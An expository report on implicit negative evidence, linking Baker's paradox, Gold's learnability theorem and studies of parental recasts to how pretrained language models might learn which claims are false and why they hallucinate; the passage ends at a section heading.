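# Implicit negative evidence in language acquisition and in language model pretraining

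## Positive, negative and indirect evidence

In the study of language learning, negative evidence is information about what a language does not allow. The usual example is the verb "donate". English speakers say both "give the books to the library" and "give the library the books". They also say "donate the books to the library", but "donate the library the books" sounds wrong to most of them, and few can remember anyone telling them to avoid it. Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1970s over how people come to know such restrictions. A related question has since come up about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from huge collections of text that contain many wrong or invented claims, and it is not obvious what in that text could teach them which claims those are.

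Linguists call the pattern with "to" the prepositional dative and the pattern without it the double-object dative. "Give" takes both, but "donate" takes only the prepositional dative. Pinker (1989), in *Learnability and Cognition*, describes "donate them a book" as sounding odd. That description is about right, since corpus studies cited by Ambridge, Pine, Rowland and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding dative overgeneralisation errors*, make these restrictions look like matters of degree. "The noise gave a headache to Paul" is bad, but it gets much better if "Paul" becomes "anyone who was unfortunate enough to be in the room". So "ungrammatical" is often shorthand for a strong and widely shared reluctance to use a form. The source of that reluctance still needs explaining.

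### The kinds of evidence

Positive evidence consists of examples of what people say in a language, with nothing marked as wrong. "She donated the books to the library" is positive evidence that "donate" takes the prepositional dative. Such examples are useful only if the learner can treat what adults say as a fair sample of what the language allows. That assumption looks safe. MacWhinney's *Item-based Constructions and the Logical Problem* cites a 1977 study that found mothers' speech to children almost perfectly well formed, which counts against Noam Chomsky's argument that the speech children hear is too full of false starts and errors to be a good guide.

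Direct negative evidence is a response showing that a learner has made an error. The response can be explicit, as when a parent says "no, we don't say it like that", or it can be a recast, in which the adult repeats the child's faulty sentence in correct form. For example, the child says "I said her no" and the parent answers "oh, you said no to her?" The idealised version is an infallible informant who judges every sentence the learner tries out. MacWhinney takes this idea from E. Mark Gold, whose 1967 theorem concerns learners without such an informant.

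Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, observe that telling children a type of sentence is bad would require a description explicit and transparent enough to pick out just the bad cases. Real corrections are much less informative. A child who learns that "donate the library the books" is wrong does not know whether the fault lies in the verb, the order of the nouns, or the idea that a library can own things.

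Indirect negative evidence is the absence of a form that the learner had reason to expect. Lasnik and Lidz trace the idea to Chomsky's work of 1981, as does Yang (2015) in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*. Suppose a child has heard "donate" several hundred times, always with "to", often in situations where the double-object form would have done just as well. The absence of that form starts to look like more than chance. A child who has heard the verb only twice can conclude almost nothing from it. The expectation matters because a child never hears most of the sentences that English allows, and their absence alone is not evidence against them. Marcus (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, includes the expectation in the definition, describing the information as concerning "something that does not appear when it was predicted to appear".

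Marcus calls indirect negative evidence "implicit negative evidence", a phrase that has caused a good deal of confusion. In research on how parents reply to children, it means recasts and similar responses, which are implicit because the adult never mentions a mistake. In research on statistical learning, it means that a sentence never occurs. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) defines it as "the absence of a sentence", and Marcus switches between "implicit" and "indirect" within a single abstract. Researchers can count recasts in transcripts, but to find out whether a child has registered an absence they need an experiment or a model of what the child expected. From here on, this report treats recasts as direct negative evidence, because somebody is reacting to an error, and absence as indirect negative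 evidence. In the titles of works on statistical learning, "implicit" refers to absence.

### Baker's paradox

The verb "donate" is well known in linguistics because of a problem that the linguist C. L. Baker set out in 1979, now called Baker's paradox. Other writers call it the logical problem of language acquisition, or the "no negative evidence" problem. It arises from a few facts, each unremarkable on its own.

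Children use verbs in patterns they have not heard with those verbs, so they can go wrong with "donate". Conwell and Demuth tested whether children who hear a made-up verb in a sentence like "I pilked the cup to Petey" know that it can also take the other dative form. *Baker's Paradox IV* (2014), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, reports that children as young as three can then produce "I pilked Petey the cup". Adults generalise in the same way. When "text" became a verb, they could say "John texted Mary the directions" without having heard it first.

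Children sometimes overgeneralise, applying a rule to words that it does not cover. Baker conjectured that they never make mistakes like "donate the library the books", but recordings of children's speech do not support this. "I said her no" is an attested type of error, and MacWhinney gives "He recommended the library the book" as another. *Baker's Paradox IV* puts the rate of overgeneralisation for datives at about 5%, roughly the rate at which children overgeneralise the past tense, as in "goed".

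Adults have a narrow grammar, N, in which "give" takes the double object and "donate" does not. A wider grammar, W, is the same except that it also lets "donate" take the double object. W allows every sentence that N allows (N ⊂ W), so every sentence a child hears from adults fits both grammars. A child who has settled on W can listen to correct English for years without meeting a sentence that W rules out. The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If a child wrongly believed that "give" never takes the double object, hearing "give me the ball" once would refute the belief.

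Yang argues that a child cannot treat everything it has not heard as forbidden, because that would rule out the productive use of language altogether. The child has to reject "donate the library the books" but still accept "pilked Petey the cup", even though it has heard neither.

The paradox also doesn't depend on children making the error. Ambridge and colleagues stress that it applies equally to a child who never says anything like "I said her no", because that child must still end up willing to extend "text" but not "say". This limits what corrections could explain, since a child who never makes the error can't be corrected for it. Hsu and Griffiths report the traditional view that parents rarely indicate that a sentence is ungrammatical and that children ignore them when they do. Ambridge and colleagues consider "no negative evidence" a misnomer, citing studies in which caregivers do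 correct such errors and children are sensitive to it. But they doubt that correction is enough, because the errors are rare and because both children and adults reject certain uses of uncommon and even newly invented verbs, on which nobody can have corrected them.

The importance of the paradox depends on what one takes the alternatives to be. Bowerman (1983), in *How do children avoid constructing an overly general grammar*, examined the view that linguistic theory should admit only grammars that children can learn from positive evidence alone. On that view, a claim about what parents do and don't say becomes a constraint on what human languages can be like, and it supports the idea that children are born with knowledge specific to language. Others look for the missing information in the speech children hear. Children might learn from the absence of a form, especially when speakers regularly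 use another form where the absent one would have served the same purpose, a pattern called preemption.

Learners might also find evidence in the verbs themselves. "Donate", "recommend" and "suggest" sound Latinate, while "give", "send" and "tell" do not, and the adults tested by Ambridge and colleagues were sensitive to this difference when they judged double-object sentences. A learner who noticed the class would not need evidence about each verb separately, but would still need some reason to think that the class as a whole does not take the double object. The same problem arises with adjectives like "asleep", which speakers do not put before a noun ("the asleep cat"). Yang argues that positive evidence is sufficient here, because "asleep" shares observable patterns of use with prepositional phrases such as "in the jar". Those phrases do not go before nouns either, and the child can extend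 the restriction from them to the adjectives.

### How developers train language models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, developers train it on text, much of it from the web, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty, called surprisal, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

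Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of the actual token lowers the combined probability of the others. This makes each prediction error look a little like a correction, but a poor one. If the text reads "she donated the books to the library", the adjustment counts against "museum" in that position, although "museum" would also have been good English. A difference between what is rare and what is impossible can emerge only over many contexts. Rohde and Plaut argued in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999) that a much smaller and older kind of network might learn the structure of a language without innate constraints. Marcus objected the same year that such networks drew no principled distinction between the rare and the impossible.

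Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often with the same objective of predicting the next token. In research on evidence, it is mainly an experimental tool, because pretraining a large model again with one fact changed would be very expensive. Researchers can instead write a few thousand documents that contain an invented claim, with or without a warning that it is false, fine-tune a model on them, and then ask it about the claim. The results may not fully carry over to pretraining, where the same claim would be scattered among a vast number of unrelated documents.

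Post-training covers what developers do to a pretrained model to turn it into a usable product. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, human raters, other models or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here the model receives something close to direct negative evidence, because a low score is a response to its own output. Post-training also makes a chatbot's behavior harder to interpret. If a chatbot declines to endorse a conspiracy theory, the reason may be post-training rather than anything the model learned from the web.

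Besides a model's behaviour, researchers can examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They can train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to tell true statements from false ones using these activations. If the probe also succeeds on statements unlike those it was trained on, this suggests that the activations carry information about truth, or about something that usually accompanies it.

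During pretraining, nobody responds to the model's mistakes, and web text doesn't mark them as errors. The model's position is similar to that of a child in Baker's paradox, but learning what is true poses a further problem. A learner can't assume that nearly everything on the web is true, as a child can assume that nearly everything adults say is grammatical. A popular falsehood may also appear far more often than its correction, so treating absence as evidence against a claim is little help in identifying it. Web text does, however, include statements about other statements. Fact-checkers write that a quotation is fake, journal editors retract papers, and publishers print "a novel" on the cover. A system trained only to predict the next token might learn from these statements to treat the claims in question as false, or it might learn only which words tend to appear around them.

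## What can be learned from correct examples alone

E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about a similar difficulty twelve years before Baker set out his paradox. Gold treated a language as a set of strings, which are finite sequences of symbols, such as sentences. A learner receives the strings of an unknown language one at a time. They may come in any order and repeat any number of times, but every string of the language must appear at least once. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It doesn't have to know that it has reached that point.

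The criterion is trivial to meet for a single language, because a learner that always guesses English will be right whenever the language is English. It is only interesting for classes of languages, where one learner has to identify every language in the class from every possible presentation of that language.

### Gold's theorem

Take the sentences "it is good", "it is very good", "it is very very good" and so on. Let L1 contain only the shortest of them, L2 the two shortest, L3 the three shortest, and L∞ all of them. If only finite languages were possible, the learner could always guess exactly the set of sentences it had heard so far. Once it had heard every sentence in the language, its guess would be correct and would stay correct. This strategy fails when L∞ is also a possibility, because the learner would never guess an infinite language, and Gold proved that every other strategy fails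 too.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a general form of the proof, which constructs, for any learner, a presentation of a language that the learner fails to learn. The presentation repeats "it is good" until the learner guesses L1, then adds "it is very good" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses L2, and so on, adding one sentence at each stage. If the learner never makes the required guess at stage n, it has heard every sentence of Ln, and nothing else, without settling on Ln, so it has failed to learn Ln. A learner that guesses L∞ early and keeps that guess fails in this way, because the presentation stays at stage n forever and nothing in it contradicts L∞. If the learner makes the required guess at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often while hearing all the sentences of L∞, so it has failed to learn L∞.

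Any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language contains a chain like this, so no learner can identify the class from positive evidence. The regular languages are one such class, even though they are simple enough for machines with a fixed number of internal states to recognise.

If each string instead comes with a label, "in" or "out", and every possible string eventually appears, the learner can number the candidate languages and always guess the first one that fits the labels so far. A wrong candidate differs from the true language on at least one string, and that string rules it out when it arrives. Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, so the learner reaches it in finite time and then never changes its guess. If the language is L3, for example, the string "it is very very very good" with the label "out" rules out L∞. This method works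 for any list of languages, as long as the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

Without labels, the same procedure gets stuck on the first candidate that contains the true language, just as the wide grammar W contains the narrow grammar N. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, quote Gold's explanation that when a learner's guess includes too much, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong". But the labelled version requires far more feedback than attentive parents could give, because parents can respond only to the sentences a child says, while Gold's learner is eventually told whether each possible string belongs to the language.

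### From the theorem to children

Many linguists and psychologists have used the theorem to argue for innate knowledge of language. They reason that because children learn without labels, they must consider only a restricted class of languages, and that this restriction must be inborn.

Gold's theorem applies even to languages with hardly any rules, as the sentences about "very good" show, and to learners with imperfect memories or biases. Some common objections wrongly assume otherwise. The proof covers every function from samples to guesses, including learners that use indirect negative evidence. A learner could give up L∞ after a thousand sentences without a long one, but it would still fail on some presentation. Johnson takes this to distinguish Gold's theorem from Baker's paradox, since a child might resolve Baker's paradox by noticing what adults never say.

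The problem is moving from Gold's sense of "learn" to the ordinary one. Gold's learner must succeed on every presentation, including one built specifically to mislead it, which is not how anyone talks to children. It must also identify the language exactly, whereas a child only needs to end up close enough to the adults around it. But Gold's standard is much lower than what children achieve in another respect, because it sets no time limit. Johnson cites an estimate that children acquire their language after about 4.3 million sentences. If Gold's learner had a fixed deadline, it could fail even with two overlapping languages. Someone could present sentences common to both until the deadline, see which language the learner picks, and continue with the other. So a class of languages could be learnable in Gold's sense but not by children, or the reverse. Johnson compares the theorem to Kurt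 Gödel's result that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't matter in ordinary use of a calculator.

The theorem also applies only to very rich classes of candidate languages, and a child may never consider some of those candidates, such as an English with exactly 212 sentences. Any finite class of languages is identifiable from positive evidence, and Chomsky's proposal that grammars differ only in the settings of a finite number of parameters would give such a class. Some restriction on the candidates is therefore necessary for success in Gold's sense. But the theorem does not specify the restriction or its source, and Gold's model does not include innateness, so the theorem supports only limited conclusions about children.

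### Learning from random samples

If sentences come from a random source rather than from someone trying to mislead the learner, the absence of a particular kind of sentence is evidence. If speakers of L∞ use more than two "very"s in one sentence out of a hundred, the chance of hearing a thousand sentences without one of these is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A learner who has heard a thousand sentences and none of this kind therefore has good reason to prefer L3.

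James Horning's 1969 Stanford thesis gave an early proof that positive evidence can be enough under assumptions of this kind. Horning studied phrase-structure grammars whose rules have probabilities. For instance, a noun phrase might become a name 30% of the time and an article plus a noun 70% of the time. Later work has applied the same Bayesian reasoning to individual verbs.

However, the example works only because speakers of L∞ use the longer sentences one time in a hundred. If they used them once in a trillion, a thousand sentences would reveal nothing. Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that randomness gives no advantage when the probabilities can be anything, because one can turn a presentation that defeats Gold's learner into a distribution that defeats a probabilistic learner. The positive results must therefore all assume something about the probabilities.

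Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, assume only that a computer program, fed with random coin flips, could have produced the linguistic input. Their ideal learner considers every program that would output what it has heard so far. It gives a program of length l bits the weight 2^−l, so that short programs count for much more than long ones, and predicts the next symbol from the weighted total. Write μ(x) for the true probability of an input x, λ(x) for the probability the learner gives it, and K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true source. One way for the learner's programs to produce x is to spell out that description first and then behave as the true source does, so

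λ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) · μ(x).

The learner's probability can therefore fall short of the true one only by a fixed factor, however long the input becomes. From this it follows that

s1 + s2 + s3 + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where sj is the expected squared difference between the learner's prediction and the true probability at the j-th binary symbol. Ray Solomonoff proved this bound in 1978. If the source took ten million bits to describe, the total on the left would stay below about 3.5 million over an endless stream, so the expected errors must shrink towards zero. Over-general hypotheses lose out along the way because they waste probability on sentences that never come.

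This answers the claim that learning from positive evidence is logically impossible. It shows much less about children, as Chater and Vitányi acknowledge. No computer could carry out the ideal learner's calculation exactly, and there is no limit on how much input the learner may need. The description of the source also has to cover far more than grammar, since predicting what people will say next requires knowing what they talk about. Chater and Vitányi also assume that the input contains no mistakes when they extend the result to judgments of grammaticality. In their 2017 paper, Vitányi and Chater replaced the uncomputable learner with an explicit algorithm. Given independent random samples and some restrictions on the class of distributions, it settles on exactly the right distribution with probability 1, but there is still no limit on how long this may take.

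A further limitation is that an ideal predictor learns to match its source, whether or not the source is accurate. If people repeat a myth nine times for every time they deny it, a better predictor will reproduce that ratio more closely.

### Making up for missing labels

In *Another look at indirect negative evidence* (2009), Clark and Lappin tried to recover something like Gold's labels from an unlabelled sample that may contain errors. A child who has often heard "I am" and "he is" followed by an adjective, but never "he am hungry", can infer that it is improbable, and from this that it is ungrammatical. The first inference, from absence to low probability, needs little more than a large random sample.

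Inferring that a sentence is ungrammatical from its low probability is harder. A long grammatical sentence may be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. A fixed cut-off won't work either, because if every grammatical sentence had a probability above one in a billion, there would have to be fewer than a billion of them. Clark and Lappin therefore let the threshold vary from sentence to sentence. In one version, it falls by a constant factor with each additional word. In another, it depends on how often speakers use the beginning and the ending of the sentence in other combinations.

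For the version with beginnings and endings, suppose that 5% of all sentences begin with "he" and 0.1% end with "am hungry". If the two parts combined freely, "he am hungry" would make up 0.005% of sentences. A threshold of a tenth of that allows for other influences. If the sentence were grammatical, a sample of ten million sentences should then contain it at least about 50 times. If it never appears, the learner can safely treat it as ungrammatical. The learner has in effect made what computer scientists call a membership query, which asks whether a string belongs to the language. Clark and Lappin show that a large sample can stand in for a limited number of such queries.

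The learner gets answers only about strings that would be frequent if they were grammatical. That may be enough to prevent many overgeneralisations, but it doesn't help with the rare sentences that syntacticians often argue about. Clark and Lappin don't prove that any particular class of languages becomes learnable in this way.

They do argue that a suitable threshold must exist, because children learn despite the mistakes they hear, and could not if the same distribution of sentences were compatible with two different languages. But if the distribution determines the language, some threshold exists trivially, because it can be set at zero for every grammatical sentence and at one for every ungrammatical sentence. Nobody could calculate that threshold without already knowing the language. The learner needs a threshold that it can work out from the sample, and whether real speech provides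 one is an empirical question.

### Producing valid sentences without knowing the language

In recent years theorists have revisited Gold's setting with language models in mind. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept the unlabelled strings and adversarial order of presentation but changed the task from identifying the language to generating new strings from it. At each step the algorithm must output a string it has not yet seen, and from some point on all its outputs must belong to the language. They proved that a single algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages.

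One of their examples uses numbers as the strings. The unknown language is a set of equally spaced integers that either runs upwards from some starting point or extends forever in both directions. No learner can identify every such language in the limit. But an algorithm given 7 and 12 can safely output 17, 22, 27 and so on, because every candidate that contains 7 and 12 also contains those. It can do this without determining the spacing or whether the sequence has a beginning.

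For other lists, which have no such safe continuation, the algorithm considers the first t candidates at step t and discards any that lack a string it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a remaining language critical if it lies inside every remaining language that comes before it in the list. Each critical language therefore lies inside the previous one. The algorithm outputs a new string from the critical language furthest down the list. Eventually it discards every language that comes before the true one and does not contain it. From then on the true language is critical, and any critical language further down the list lies inside it, so the algorithm's outputs are valid even though it never identifies the true language.

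Gold's learner can get stuck on a language that is too large. This algorithm avoids that by moving to smaller languages, so it may end up using only a small part of the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth, and asked whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range.

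The result offers limited reassurance about language models. A chatbot that did nothing but generate new true statements from a few endlessly extendable arithmetic patterns would meet the definition of success. The algorithm also receives no signal when its outputs have become reliable. Finally, the result assumes that every input string is valid, which is not true of text from the web.

### Detecting false statements

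The same framework can describe facts as well as grammar. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats the "language" as the set of all true statements, so each candidate language is a way the world might be. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can also check whether a language model can produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on a permanent answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement, which researchers call a hallucination.

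Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting a model's false statements from examples of true statements alone is possible for exactly those classes that Gold's learner can identify. If a learner can identify the set of true statements, the detector checks all possible statements in order for one that the model produces but that is not in the set.

The proof in the other direction uses a working detector to identify the language. The learner runs the detector on each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out when that statement appears among the examples. Positive examples can't rule out a candidate that contains every true statement and some false ones, but the detector eventually flags it. Eventually, the first candidate in the list that passes both tests is the correct one.

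Their example contains a small mistake that doesn't affect the theorem. They state that no detector exists for a collection in which each candidate language consists of the multiples of some whole number. But a learner can identify these languages by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen, so by their theorem a detector does exist.

Detection becomes possible for every numbered list of languages when errors are labelled. The detector reports no hallucinations until it receives a statement labelled "false" that the model can produce. Such a statement eventually arrives if the model hallucinates, and never arrives otherwise.

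Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but the support seems fairly weak. The guarantee requires every false statement to eventually receive a correct label, while human raters judge only a small sample and sometimes make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. The detector also determines only whether a model hallucinates at all, and current models are already known to do so sometimes. In practice, people want to know which statements are false. Labels on some statements help with others only if true and false statements differ in some regular way, which the theorem does not assume.

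The negative half of the result has limits similar to those of Gold's theorem. It shows that no detector can succeed in every possible world when given only a list of true statements. Karbasi and colleagues note that the result also holds when the examples are presented at random, but presumably only if the probabilities are as unrestricted as in Angluin's theorem. Web text also differs from such a list because it mixes in falsehoods and refutations.

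### How often a pretrained model must err

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for a lower limit on a model's error rate after pretraining. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid strings. Then they imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. A language model can serve as a classifier on this test if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

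error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates an error. The term δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's output is above the threshold and how often real text is.

The bound comes from adding the model's errors above the threshold to those below it. Suppose a tenth of all possible errors lie above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Now suppose a tenth of real text falls below the threshold. A calibrated model then also puts about a tenth of its probability there. Valid strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors must account for the rest. The factor of 2 appears because the misclassification rate gives each half of the test a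 weight of one half.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model puts too much or too little total probability above the threshold, rescaling would reduce its average surprisal, so training pushes the model toward that correction. Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but is a very bad model of the text it learned from.

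The bound becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing else in the text helps a model guess. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate is then at least about as high as the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of them wrong. This figure leaves out some correction terms that matter for small samples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

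Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a related bound for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) restates that result and spells out its assumptions. True statements must be rare among plausible ones, and the plausible statements missing from the corpus must look about equally likely to be true. Birthdays fit these assumptions quite well, but much other knowledge doesn't. For example, a model can infer that a particular village in Norway has cold winters without ever having read it.

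The test in this proof includes labelled errors, but the model isn't trained on them. The proof classifies each response as valid or invalid by comparing the model's probability for it with a cut-off of 1/|E|, much as Clark and Lappin use thresholds for grammar. Labels are introduced later, in post-training and evaluation, and they may not make the model more cautious. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 75% confident, and deducting three points for a wrong answer against one point for a right one.

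Kalai and colleagues don't formally analyze errors in the training text, but they point out that such errors should only increase a model's error rate, so their lower bound still applies in practice. The bound concerns a model that lacks information about rare facts. It doesn't explain how a model could distinguish a popular false claim from a true one when both appear equally often and are stated with equal confidence.

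## Do parents correct children's grammar, and does it help?

Parents give children far less than the complete labels in Gold's model, but they might give enough feedback to help a child give up a particular error, such as "goed" or "I said her no". Researchers have argued about this for more than fifty years, partly because it involves four questions that are easy to confuse: whether parents react to errors, whether they react differently to correct sentences, whether children use the difference, and whether they need it. If parents reacted the same way to both, children couldn't use the reactions to identify errors. Even if the reactions differed, children might not notice, or might learn from a correction something they could have learned without it.

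### What parents approve of

Discussion of this question usually starts with a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, who used recordings of American children talking to their parents at home. They compared how many of the children's sentences were grammatical when parents replied with approval, such as "that's right" or "very good", and when they replied with disapproval, such as "that's wrong" or "no". They found no difference. Parents seemed to respond instead to whether the child had said something true. When a boy known as Adam said "And Walt Disney comes on Tuesday", which is grammatical, his mother answered "No, he does not". In the same set of recordings, a parent answered "That's right" to the ungrammatical sentence "Mama isn't boy, he a girl".

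Later studies have confirmed this result, but it is narrower than many people assumed. Seedhouse (2010), in *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*, objects that Brown and Hanlon searched for a few words, then drew a conclusion about approval and disapproval in general. Adults have a good reason not to say "no" to bad grammar. A mother who answered "no" to "Mama isn't boy" would seem to deny that she is a woman. The obvious way for her to correct the grammar and keep the conversation going is to agree with the child and use the correct form in her reply.

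Seedhouse searched one of Adam's transcripts, two hours out of 110, for places where an adult changed the grammar of Adam's sentence and Adam then used the changed form. At three years and four months, Adam asks "did he took his pencil sharpener?" His mother asks the same question with "take", and a few lines later Adam says "did he take it?" So the recordings that made people doubt that grammatical feedback exists do contain some. It is less clear that Adam learned anything from it, because children often switch between right and wrong forms without any help. In *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995) found 108 cases where Adam used the same noun both with and without an article in a single turn, dropping the article 59 times and adding it 49 times.

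### Repetitions and questions

By the 1980s researchers had begun to count subtler reactions. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, studied 40 mothers and their children, ten pairs at each age from two to five. They too found that open approval didn't depend on grammar. But mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21% of their children's ungrammatical sentences, counting exact repetitions, recasts and expansions, and a smaller share of the grammatical ones. The difference did not appear with three- and four-year-olds. This is a problem for the idea that recasts solve Baker's paradox, because children still make errors like "I said her no" well after their third birthday.

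In *Feedback to first language learners*, Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) considered a wider range of replies. They argued that two-year-olds already talk to communicate, so they might take any reply that holds up the conversation as negative. They recorded four middle-class, college-educated mothers, each at home with her first child, aged about two. The mothers replied by repeating what the child had said, asking for clarification, or carrying on with the conversation.

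Only 3% of the replies, on average, were explicit corrections, and these were at least as likely to follow a well-formed utterance as an ill-formed one. Almost all of them concerned meaning, as when a boy said "orange juice" and his mother replied that it wasn't orange. Clarification questions were much more common, at 26%, and their use depended on whether the child had made an error. Three of the four mothers responded to ill-formed utterances with a clarification question more often than with anything else, while all four usually continued the conversation after a well-formed one. Brown and Hanlon had found no sign that parents understood ungrammatical sentences less well, but they had checked only questions and negatives.

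Much of this may not have been a reaction to grammar. Demetras and colleagues counted an utterance as ill-formed if it contained a mispronunciation, was unfinished, or mixed real words with unintelligible sounds, and any listener would query some of those. When a boy said only "hat" and his mother asked "She has a hat on?", she may simply not have known what he meant. The researchers asked six judges to work out what kind of error each of these indirect replies was responding to. The judges could do this reliably only for mispronunciations like "evelator", and a two-year-old who doesn't yet know the grammar is unlikely to do better.

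The two studies also seem to disagree about repetition, since the mothers recorded by Demetras and colleagues were more likely to repeat well-formed utterances exactly. The disagreement probably comes from the coding, because the 1984 study put exact repetitions and recasts in one category. Morgan and colleagues reviewed five such studies and found agreement that, early in learning, ungrammatical utterances are more likely to draw recasts or expansions, while grammatical ones are more likely to draw exact repetitions or replies that just continue the conversation. So young children seem to get feedback, some of which depends on the error, at least in the kinds of families that researchers have recorded.

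How often adults recast errors is less certain. Bohannon and Stanowicz (1988) found that adults recast about 15% of children's ill-formed utterances. Morgan and colleagues looked only at missing articles, as in "sun fall down", and found that 35% to 41% of adult replies to these supplied an article or a similar word. Missing articles are among the most common errors young children make, so if adults recast them this often but recast only about 15% of errors overall, they must recast some other errors very rarely.

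### Marcus's objections

Bohannon and Stanowicz thought that if adults do provide corrective feedback, many of the innate constraints linguists have proposed would be unnecessary. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, replied that nobody had explained how a child could use such feedback. He calls it noisy because a mother who repeats her child's ungrammatical sentences somewhat more often than the grammatical ones still repeats many grammatical ones and lets most ungrammatical ones pass.

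An example with round numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that a mother repeats 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 10% of grammatical ones, and that a child begins with even odds on whether a certain sentence is grammatical. If the mother repeats it, the odds that it is ungrammatical double, because 0.2/0.1 = 2. If she gives some other reply, the odds shrink a little, by a factor of 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. Suppose the sentence is in fact ungrammatical and the child says it 50 times. The mother will repeat it about ten times, and the odds will then be

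2^10 × (8/9)^40 ≈ 9 to 1.

To reach 50 to 1, the child would have to say the sentence about 90 times. By Marcus's own estimate, deciding with reasonable certainty that a sentence is ungrammatical would require a child to say it word for word at least 85 times, which children don't do.

But the estimate assumes that the child keeps a separate tally for each sentence. Adam left out a required article 2,077 times in the 29 two-hour recordings that Morgan and colleagues used, or about 70 times per recording. If he treated all of these as one error, he could collect 85 replies in an afternoon. To do that, he would already have to see that "sun fall down" and "I want piece of it" might have the same thing wrong with them. Plenty of other features of the two sentences could be at fault, and picking out the right one is a large part of what the child has to learn. So the figure of 85 is probably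 much too high for a child who groups errors sensibly, but the argument then depends on where the sensible grouping comes from, which is close to what the two sides were already disputing.

Marcus also argued that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. Both the fading of the effect after age two and the uneven rate of recasts fit this. But feedback could still help the children who get it. If some children learn from recasts and others from puzzled questions, no single kind of feedback is necessary, even though each helps some children. Marcus was mainly arguing about whether feedback is necessary, and his objection is much stronger on that question than on whether feedback helps.

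His last objection is that the pattern may be an artefact of how researchers define the categories. Nearly everything parents say is grammatical, and an exact repetition of an ungrammatical sentence would itself be ungrammatical. Exact repetitions will therefore mostly follow grammatical sentences, whatever the parent thinks of the child's grammar.

*Of mouses and mans* (Waller, Nozari and Yurovsky, 2022), a much larger study, searched British and North American recordings of 223 children for eight irregular plurals, such as "mice" and "feet". The children got about 8% of them wrong. Parents responded to 27.3% of the errors by switching to the correct form, and they never switched to a different form after a correct plural. Waller and colleagues conclude that recasts could be a powerful signal, since a child who hears one can be sure that it made a mistake. But to "recast" a correct plural,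 a parent would have to answer "mice" with "mouses", and adults have no reason to do that. The lack of recasts after correct plurals therefore follows almost directly from the definition of a recast. A recast is informative only to a child who already trusts the adult's form over its own, and such a child might learn just as much from overhearing "mice" in another conversation.

In the same recordings, exact repetition was only weak evidence that a child's plural was correct. Parents repeated 34.1% of correct plurals but also 16.1% of incorrect ones, so children sometimes hear an adult say "mouses". A child who hears a repetition can raise its estimate that the plural was correct from 92% to about 96%.

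### Do recasts change what children say?

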